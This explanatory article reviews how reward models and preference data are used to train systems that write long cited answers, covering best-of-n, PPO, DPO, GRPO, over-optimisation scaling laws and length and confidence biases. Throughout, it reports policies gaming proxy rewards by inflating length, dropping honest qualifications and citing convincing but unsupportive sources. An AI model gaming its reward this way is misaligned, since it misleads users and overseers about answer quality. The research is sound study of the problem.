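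They also trained both kinds of predictor on 30,000 new pairs, divided into four groups by response length. Reward models performed about equally well regardless of which group they were trained on. Generative judges tended to do better when trained on longer responses, so a judge trained mostly on short chat replies may need new comparisons of longer responses before it can assess long explanations.

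## How a policy is improved with the score

In WebGPT and GopherCite, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both produced answers that people rated more highly. Both methods eventually stop improving the answers, because a reward model also gives high scores to some bad answers, and enough optimization against those scores will produce them.

### Choosing the best of n answers

WebGPT browses the web again for each of its n attempts at a question. GopherCite gives its policy one of Google's top pages at a time, cycling through them until it has enough answers. GopherCite's reward model therefore chooses between sources as well as wordings.

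Suppose the policy writes n answers and then one more, to compare with the best of them. If no two scores are equal, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score. The extra answer therefore wins with probability 1/(n + 1), and the selected answer wins with probability

n / (n + 1).

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, beats a single answer from the same policy at most n/(n+1) of the time. The limit is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64, so most of the gain comes from the first few answers. A win here means a higher score from the reward model, and human readers may disagree with it.

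### Training the policy on its scores

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average score minus a charge for moving away from the starting model. If π is the policy, π₀ the starting model, x a question and y an answer, the objective is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers generated by the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An answer that has become five times as probable as it was at the start contributes log 5, or about 1.6 nats. If β is 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.16 points of reward.

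This KL penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since a policy that only maximized the score could end up giving one high-scoring answer every time. In theory, the policy that does best on this objective is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model can give only two answers, with equal probability, and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.5 this rises to 88%, and with β = 0.1 it is almost 100%. For real answers nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible text, so developers approach the best policy through training.

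WebGPT uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy answers a batch of questions and the reward model scores the answers. A separate network, the critic, estimates how much reward the policy would normally earn, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. Training makes words and commands that led to a positive advantage more probable, and those that led to a negative advantage less probable. PPO also limits each update. If the limit is 20%, raising the probability of a word with a positive advantage by more than 20% in one round brings no further benefit, so a few lucky answers can't change the policy too much.

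Nakano and colleagues gave the policy its score at the end of each browsing session and applied the KL penalty to every token. After each session, the policy wrote 15 more answers from the same quotations, which made learning about twice as efficient. Menick and colleagues used an older method, advantage actor-critic, which has a critic like PPO but lacks PPO's limit on each update.

### Training directly on comparisons

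Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy and solved it for the score:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome term, Z, depends only on the question. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so Z cancels out. This leaves

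P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x))])).

Every term is now a probability that a language model can compute. DPO adjusts the policy to reduce the usual cross-entropy loss on human comparisons, using this formula to predict the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. At the start, π and π₀ are the same, so the prediction for every pair is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the prediction rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41.

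In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. The tests didn't include long answers with references. DPO learns only from the answers in its comparisons, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model scores new answers as the policy changes. DPO saves a lot of computation by not generating and scoring new answers, but it gets no direct feedback on the kinds of answer that the policy starts to write only during training.

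### WebGPT's results

Nakano and colleagues compared both uses of the reward model with their imitation model, the policy trained only on demonstrations. The figures are for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Answers from | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation model, best of 64 | Imitation model, one answer | 68% |
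| Reinforcement learning, one answer | Imitation model, one answer | 58% |
| Imitation model, best of 64 | Human demonstrators | 56% |
| Imitation model, best of 64 | Top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

The best of 64 answers would beat a single answer about 98% of the time according to the reward model's scores, but people preferred it only 68% of the time. Part of the gap comes from disagreement among annotators. If these pairs were as hard to judge as the ones used to measure agreement, even an answer that most people preferred in every pair would win only 73% to 84% of individual judgments.

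Nakano and colleagues offered four possible reasons why best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning:

1. Best-of-64 uses far more computation on each question, and having many attempts may simply help.
2. The web is unpredictable. With many attempts, the model can visit many more sites and the reward model can judge what it found with hindsight.
3. Most of the reward model's training answers came from imitation models and best-of-n selection. Its scores may therefore be more reliable for such answers than for those of a policy trained with reinforcement learning.
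4. Reinforcement learning depends on settings that developers have to tune, and best-of-n selection does not.

These explanations were not tested separately. The first two would apply even with a perfect reward model, because a policy that answers once can't look back over 64 searches. The last two suggest that reinforcement learning could have done better with more suitable comparisons or better settings.

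Applying best-of-n selection to the policy trained with reinforcement learning brought little improvement over best-of-n selection alone. Both methods relied on the same reward model, so they were affected by the same errors in it. Reinforcement learning also made the policy's answers less varied, which left best-of-n selection with fewer distinct answers to choose from. The developers therefore left reinforcement learning out of their main evaluations.

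They also asked how best to spend a fixed amount of computation on each question, since a small model can write many answers with the computation a large model needs for one. Some best-of-n selection was usually worthwhile, but beyond a certain point it was better to spend the computation on a larger model. Four answers suited the model with 760 million parameters, 16 suited the 13-billion-parameter model, and 64 suited the 175-billion-parameter model.

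The 69% win rate against Reddit answers is less impressive than it looks. Many ELI5 questions get only a few low-effort replies, and contractors may have noticed the difference in style even without references. The demonstrators, by contrast, used the same browser as the model and followed instructions similar to those for the comparisons. Still, Krishna and colleagues' best model had won only 23% of its comparisons with Reddit answers, although it used much less computation than even the smallest WebGPT model.

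### GopherCite's results

Menick and colleagues measured how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported by its quotation. This table shows the results for 121 ELI5 questions, with margins of error at 90% confidence.

| System | Plausible and supported |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised training, one answer | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Supervised training, best of 64 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
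| Reinforcement learning, best of 16 | 66.9% ± 7.0 |

As with WebGPT, best-of-n selection helped more than reinforcement learning. But combining the two seemed to help here, and the policy trained with reinforcement learning did better on ELI5 at every number of answers the researchers tried. With so few questions, the 9-point lead in the last two rows could be partly chance. The researchers chose 16 answers because that number gave the best results in their tests, which slightly favours the combined system.

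On short factual questions from Natural Questions, the order was reversed. The best of 64 answers was plausible and supported 80.0% of the time after supervised training alone, against 74.8% when reinforcement learning was added. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had reduced the variety of the answers and had focused on ELI5 questions. Reduced variety may have hurt GopherCite less than WebGPT on ELI5 because GopherCite's attempts start from different web pages, so they differ even when the policy is fairly predictable.

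The share of comparisons in which people preferred GopherCite's answers rose less than these ratings. Raters preferred the best of 64 GopherCite answers to a top Reddit answer containing links 41.7% of the time after supervised training and 42.9% after reinforcement learning. These figures aren't comparable with WebGPT's 69%, because Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top Reddit answer had a link, and such answers tend to be better than average. GopherCite's answers were also shorter than the Reddit ones, and raters often chose by structure when the content was similar.

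GopherCite declines a question when its answer scores below a threshold, which removes some good answers along with bad ones. If it declines 30% of ELI5 questions and exactly 80% of its remaining answers are good, every 100 questions produce 56 good answers and 14 bad ones, compared with 67 good and 33 bad without declining. The threshold therefore removes about 19 bad answers and 11 good ones. Menick and colleagues also tried two thresholds based on the probability that each of their policies gave to the answer, but the reward model's score worked better than either.

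### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Over-optimisation means pushing a learned score so hard that it keeps rising while the quality it stands for stops rising or falls. For the policy that Menick and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, at least one part of quality fell this way on ELI5. Choosing from more candidate answers can only raise the score, but raters found a smaller share of the selected answers plausible as the number of candidates grew.

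Over-optimisation is expensive to study with people because measuring small differences in quality takes a great many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and always labelled the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They used these labels to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then used the proxies for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. They could measure the quality of the results as often as they liked, because quality was defined as the gold model's score.

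The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score R well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 148 answers per question. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Quality falls more slowly after this peak because the logarithm grows more slowly than d. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting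 model, where its slope is infinite.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the proxy than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but it didn't over-optimise noticeably more.

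Gao and colleagues describe several ways in which a proxy score can differ from true quality, including random error. Suppose that the score is true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point above average in true quality, because noise accounts for half of the difference. Noise of this kind makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score, but it can't make quality fall.

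For that to happen, the proxy must be wrong about answers unlike those in its training data. If the longer answer was better in every comparison it learned from, its scores may keep rising with length well after extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

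The gold model makes these experiments possible but limits what they show about people. Human annotators contradict each other and sometimes pick an answer that only looks good. Neither happens when the preferred answer is always the one with the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues mention seeing similar-looking curves with WebGPT's questions and browser, but they give no figures.

### How far each method moves the policy

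Best-of-n selection can't take a policy very far from where it started. However high an answer scores, choosing from n attempts makes it at most n times as probable as before. The KL divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this value, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper limit. They also proved that it is close to the true value when the policy rarely writes the same answer twice, as with long answers. If a policy has only two equally likely answers, the true value never exceeds 0.69 nats, no matter how large n is.

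WebGPT used the KL divergence from the imitation model, summed over a whole browsing session, to decide when to stop reinforcement learning.

| WebGPT model | Best-of-n | Most that selection can move it | Where reinforcement learning stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 760 million parameters | 4 answers | 0.6 nats | 10.5 nats |
| 13 billion parameters | 16 answers | 1.8 nats | 6.8 nats |
| 175 billion parameters | 64 answers | 3.2 nats | about 12 nats |

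Reinforcement learning therefore moved the largest policy almost four times as far as best-of-64 could have, for a smaller gain. This doesn't prove that the policy was more over-optimised, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve a policy and to over-optimise it. They warn against using KL to compare the two methods. A policy can change its wording in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting quality. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

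But the distance matters for the reward model. A policy at 12 nats writes many answers that the imitation model would hardly ever write, and most of WebGPT's comparisons were between answers from imitation models and best-of-n selection. This fits the developers' third explanation for the weaker result.

### Checking with a second reward model

When developers use a reward model to pick an answer, its score for that answer is a biased estimate of quality, because selection favours answers whose scores are too high. Nakano and colleagues therefore trained a second, "validation" reward model on a separate part of their comparisons. The first model picked the best of n answers and the second scored the winner. If the first model had overrated an answer because of a chance pattern in its training data, the second would probably not overrate it too.

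They also found a way to avoid writing n new answers for every measurement. They took N answers to a question and sorted them from lowest to highest by the first model's score. If V₁ to V_N are the second model's scores in that order, the average result of best-of-n is

the sum over i from n to N of C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) × V_i,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each weight is the probability that answer i would win in a random group of n. With four answers and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 from lowest to highest. The same four answers also give results for n = 3 and n = 4.

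For n up to 64, the second model was good at predicting human preferences between the best-of-n answers and the imitation model's single answers. But the developers found it reliable only for policies not trained with reinforcement learning, and they expected its predictions to be too favourable for much larger n. Both models also learned from the same contractors' judgments. If those contractors tended to favour confident or well-presented answers, both models could learn the same bias, and comparing them would not reveal it.

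### Training on long answers since 2025

Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in place of PPO. As *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains, GRPO does away with the critic. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the estimate of what it would normally earn. In the usual version, the advantage of each answer is

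(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Four answers with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. GRPO otherwise works much like PPO, with the same limit on each update and usually a KL penalty, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes.

Subtracting the average suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because its scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same question. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier, because the policy then learns as much from tiny differences, which may be noise, as from large ones. For example, rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0.

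*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* tests which reward works best with GRPO on questions from ELI5 and two sets of general instructions. The researchers trained PrefBERT, a small scoring model with 150 million parameters, on about 19,000 rated examples rather than on comparisons. Given an answer and a reference answer, it predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5. They compared it with ROUGE-L, BERTScore (which compares the meaning of words instead of their spelling) and GRM-Llama-3B, a reward model trained on about 80,000 preference pairs.

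The researchers used each reward to train a copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. GPT-4 and four of the researchers then rated the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers didn't know which model had written each answer.

| Reward used in training | GPT-4's rating on ELI5 | Human rating on ELI5 | Average length, all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 3.90 | 3.31 | 194 words |
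| ROUGE-L | 3.66 | 3.40 | 182 words |
| BERTScore | 3.79 | 2.95 | 180 words |
| PrefBERT | 4.09 | 3.55 | 258 words |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 4.29 | 2.30 | 710 words |

Training the policy against the reward model learned from preferences produced the answers that GPT-4 rated best and people rated worst. The reward model's scores rose with length, and within 60 training steps the policy was writing answers as long as the software allowed. Human ratings confirm that this is over-optimisation on a long-form task. GPT-4's ratings missed it, apparently because GPT-4 shared the reward model's bias towards long answers.

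PrefBERT's advantage over the original model is less certain. The human evaluation was small, the raters were the researchers who had built PrefBERT, and some of the published figures conflict. For example, PrefBERT's overall human rating is reported as 3.36, which is lower than its rating on each of the three sets of questions. These problems are much less likely to explain the gap of more than a point between PrefBERT and GRM-Llama-3B on ELI5. PrefBERT also needs a reference answer for every training question.

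*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares answers with each other instead of scoring each one separately. The policy writes several answers to each question, and these compete in repeated tournaments judged against a rubric. The points each answer wins become its reward. This suits GRPO, which depends only on how each answer compares with the rest of its group. Other recent systems add up scores for separate criteria or reward an answer sentence by sentence.

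### Limiting over-optimisation

A KL penalty is the standard precaution, but Gao and colleagues found it worked no better than stopping the training early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Collecting new comparisons during training should help more, because the reward model can then learn about the answers that the policy currently writes. Menick and colleagues did this with GopherCite. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula gives

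k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra quality is βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Neither assumption was tested.

The question of how far to push a policy depends on how many comparisons its reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the connection for a simplified case in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they proved that the average gain in quality can't exceed

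σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that would suit a given question. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit, and it risks over-optimisation. The logarithm also means that more data brings slow progress. When comparisons are the limit, doubling the possible gain takes roughly the fourth power of the original number.

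To test the theory, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. For each proxy, they measured the highest quality that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. This peak rose almost exactly in line with the square root of log M, even after they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

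WebGPT's reward model learned from about 16,000 comparisons, for which log(1 + 2pM) is at most 10.4. Its developers stopped reinforcement learning at around 12 nats, so by this measure they optimized slightly too much. But the theory assumes that a reward model learns nothing about responses outside its comparisons, and a neural network is useful because it generalizes to new answers. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their results with human preferences or with a policy that they train.

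They also point to two ways of making the score harder to exploit. One is pessimism, which lowers an answer's score when the reward model has little evidence about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar idea when they took a cautious score from the bottom 1% of each distribution. The other is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by using the lowest. An answer then gets a high score only if every model rates it highly, so a mistake in one model is less likely to produce a high reward. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose work Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded in 2023 that such ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistakes, and if they all overrate an answer, even the lowest score is too high.

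## Whether a preferred answer is a better answer

The case for training on human preferences is an argument in three steps:

1. Annotators prefer better answers.
2. The reward model learns what makes those answers better.
3. Raising the reward model's score therefore makes answers better.

The first two steps don't have to hold every time. Random mistakes only slow the improvement, but a policy can earn reward by exploiting consistent ones, which is one cause of over-optimisation. If annotators lean towards confident answers, for example, training makes answers more confident whether or not they improve.

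If "better" means "preferred", annotators prefer better answers by definition. But people who ask factual questions usually also want an answer that is true and fair to the evidence. Someone who picks an answer after five minutes might reject it after learning that it was false. Whether preferred answers are better in this sense therefore depends on how often annotators' quick choices match the ones they would make with all the facts.

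### Length as a shortcut

Even if annotators choose well, a reward model can learn the wrong thing from their choices. On pairs of WebGPT answers, trained predictors matched people's preferences only slightly more often than a rule that picks the longer answer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when a policy trains on a reward model's scores.

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" trained a reward model on 19,600 WebGPT comparisons, then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter language model against it. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To measure how much of the extra reward came from length, the paper sorted answers from before and after training into 20-token length groups and compared rewards within each group. The average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so about 2% of the gain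 came from something other than length.

They repeated the experiment with votes on technical questions from Stack Exchange and with RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a language model had written deliberately better and worse replies. They also trained policies whose only reward was length. With a target of L tokens, this reward was

1 − |length / L − 1|.

For WebGPT's questions, the target was 156 tokens, so a 156-token answer earned 1 and a 78-token answer earned 0.5. The table's last two columns show how often each trained policy beat the starting model.

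| Data | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins with the reward model | Wins with length as the only reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 and 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on answer length, with no human preference data, worked about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. The judges were language models that imitate human annotators, and such judges often favour long answers themselves, but this bias can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT's questions, while the policy trained on length alone won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. The researchers suspect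 that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to write more descriptively to reach the target length.

The 2% figure is less certain than the others because few answers after training were as short as the answers before it, which left little to compare within each group. With a stronger KL penalty, the answers stayed closer in length and 15% of the gain was not due to length, but the gain itself was much smaller.

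WebGPT's largest reward model had 175 billion parameters, 25 times as many as the one Singhal and colleagues trained. But Nakano and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. At that rate, a model 25 times as large would be about 2 points more accurate.

Annotators favoured length only slightly, choosing the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT's comparisons. Yet among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's predictions during training to see why. For most comparisons, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly picked the longer answer. Length is easy to detect in noisy data, and the model came to favour it more strongly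 than the annotators did.

### Correcting for length

A longer answer is sometimes better because it explains a cause that a shorter one omits, so a good reward model may give longer answers higher scores on average. A fairer test for unnecessary length is whether the answers can be shortened without making them worse.

On WebGPT's questions, several of Singhal and colleagues' corrections achieved this. The table compares each corrected policy with the one from standard training.

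| Policy | Average length | Wins against standard training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 100 tokens | 42% |
| Standard training | 230 tokens | 50% |
| Rewards rescaled using recent averages | 128 tokens | 49% |
| Training ignores answers above a length limit | 127 tokens | 48% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens | 45% |
| Reward model also learns from mismatched answers | 139 tokens | 49% |
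| Reward model learns only from hard comparisons | 141 tokens | 44% |

Three of these corrections shortened the answers by about 40% or more with no clear loss. The missing 90 to 100 tokens apparently added almost nothing the judges valued. If the judges favoured long answers, the shorter ones may even have been better.

The researchers paired an answer to one question with an answer to a different question, which the reward model had to reject. Length doesn't help with such pairs, so the model has to score answers by how well they fit the question. This cut the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%.

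No correction worked on all three datasets. Subtracting a length penalty stopped the policy from learning on WebGPT's questions. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation with length, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked well on Stack Exchange, where the trained policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and still beat standard training 57% of the time.

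Later researchers built length control into the reward model or the training method. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model that learns two scores from the same comparisons. The training loss pushes one score to capture the influence of length and the other to capture quality, and reinforcement learning uses only the quality score. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the scores from the reward model least affected by length still had a correlation of 0.468 with length.

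More recent results look better. According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled the average response length of Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the researchers rescaled the rewards to discourage needless length, responses averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The benchmark covers general chat requests, so the method still needs testing on long answers with references.

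Correcting for length bias can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can become longer and stay correct. For each problem, they compared a wrong answer (about 184 words) with a correct one (about 171 words) and with a wordy version of the correct one (about 477 words). An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, picked the correct answer less often when it was long and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above it.

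All five models also gave higher scores to a wrong answer stated directly than to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained such a phrase. This matters for long explanations, where an honest writer often has to say that the evidence is uncertain.

Fein and colleagues reduced both problems by editing the numbers inside the reward model. They averaged the model's internal numbers for wordy answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and treated the difference as a direction p that represents wordiness. If h is the list of numbers for a new answer and p has length 1, they replaced h with

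h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The reward model then computes its score from what remains. This narrowed the gap between long and short correct answers without lowering accuracy in general. It was much less effective against a model's tendency to reward agreement with the user, which doesn't seem to lie along a single direction.

### When one bias replaces another

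Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward. They ran each penalty setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
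| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift. A likely explanation is that the policy cut qualifications first, because they take up words and reward models tend to score them down anyway. The penalty was also fairly severe, and a milder one might do less harm. Ten extra tokens lowered a response's score by 0.8 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula reduces its chance of beating an otherwise equal response from 50% to 31%.

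A developer who had measured only length would have called this correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such a mistake, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The result of a correction also depends on the policy trained against it, so policies that start out different can end up with different faults. The researchers recommend measuring the length, confidence and accuracy of answers from the trained policy. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

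Their tests also showed that an average over many questions can hide length bias. When they pooled all the responses on a chat benchmark, one published correction lowered the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newest reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer ones. Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same question, so the relevant correlation is the one within each question, not the pooled one.

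### Supported answers that are false

Even if a reward model learns exactly what annotators choose, its score is only as good as their choices. WebGPT and GopherCite both asked annotators to judge whether evidence supported an answer. The developers of both systems later checked how often their answers were true, using TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. TruthfulQA counts an answer such as "I have no comment" as true but uninformative.

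| System | True | True and informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher, before fine-tuning | 31.0% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| WebGPT, best of 64 | 75% | 54% |

GopherCite's answers were true less often than those of Gopher, the model it came from, mainly because GopherCite nearly always gave a definite answer while Gopher sometimes avoided the question. Yet raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported. Even if these included every true answer, at least 37% of all its answers were false but judged plausible and supported.

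When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported, although their comments suggest they knew the claims weren't literally true.

These examples are unusual, and clearer instructions might have fixed some of them. But Menick and colleagues point to a deeper problem. GopherCite must support its answer with a quotation, and few pages state that an energy drink doesn't make people grow wings, so it can find a quotation for the false answer but not for the true one. It did better when someone had published a correction. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, it answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the myth that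 people use only part of it.

WebGPT's result is much stronger. Its answers were true more often, and both true and informative more often, than those of every version of GPT-3 that its developers tested. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it said that you might cut yourself, while GPT-3 with one prompt predicted seven years of bad luck. Nakano and colleagues credit the search engine's filtering and their instructions to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite's developers, by contrast, passed pages to the model regardless of source. WebGPT still sometimes relied on poor sources, and in one answer said that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

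This doesn't show that learning from preferences made WebGPT more truthful. WebGPT differed from GPT-3 in several ways, including web access, demonstrations and best-of-n selection, and nobody measured their effects on truth separately. WebGPT's scores are also hard to compare with GopherCite's, because the two systems used different language models and different raters. About a fifth of WebGPT's answers were true but uninformative, compared with almost none of GopherCite's.

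One remedy is to check facts separately instead of relying on the preference. Both TruthfulQA results come from such checks, and without one, GopherCite's developers would have seen only the high ratings for support. The check was practical because TruthfulQA lists correct and incorrect answers for every question, but no such list exists for long explanations. On ELI5, contractors rated WebGPT's factual accuracy about as highly as the demonstrators', but WebGPT's developers found that contractors had trouble spotting subtle fabrications.

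### Do people reward citations that don't support the claim?

Nakano and colleagues warned that models would learn to choose convincing references. They also noted that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so people may trust it too much. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on whether this happens. On its website, people put questions to two anonymous AI systems with web access and voted for the better response. The site collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models in seven weeks.

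The researchers added features of the responses to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimated a coefficient for how strongly each feature goes with winning votes. People tended to choose longer responses (coefficient 0.334) and responses with more citations (0.209). The researchers then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

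| Type of citation | Coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| The page supports the claim | 0.29 |
| The page is irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| The page contradicts the claim | no significant effect |

If two responses are otherwise equal, the one with a one-unit advantage in citations on the study's scale has a 57% chance of winning, whether the extra citations are supporting or irrelevant. Voters apparently didn't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones.

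Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A response with many citations may also be more thorough, and voters may have liked it for that reason. Some "irrelevant" pages covered a related topic or supported a slightly different claim, so a reader might still have found them useful. Even so, if voters had checked citations carefully, supporting citations would likely have helped a response considerably more than irrelevant ones.

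Search Arena's voters were ordinary users who weren't told to check anything. WebGPT's contractors had instructions for judging how well claims were supported, which should have made them harder to impress, but they could skip the detailed checks in most tasks.

Another reply is to hire specialists, since Xu and colleagues' experts mentioned factual accuracy more often than WebGPT's contractors did. In Search Arena, three expert annotators judged 100 pairs of answers and agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. Specialists would therefore produce noticeably different training data, but it is less clear whether the data would be better. The Search Arena researchers argue that only the person who asked a question knows what they wanted from the answer, and experts also disagree with one another. None of these studies trained a policy on experts' choices and then checked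 whether its answers were true more often.

### Judges with little time

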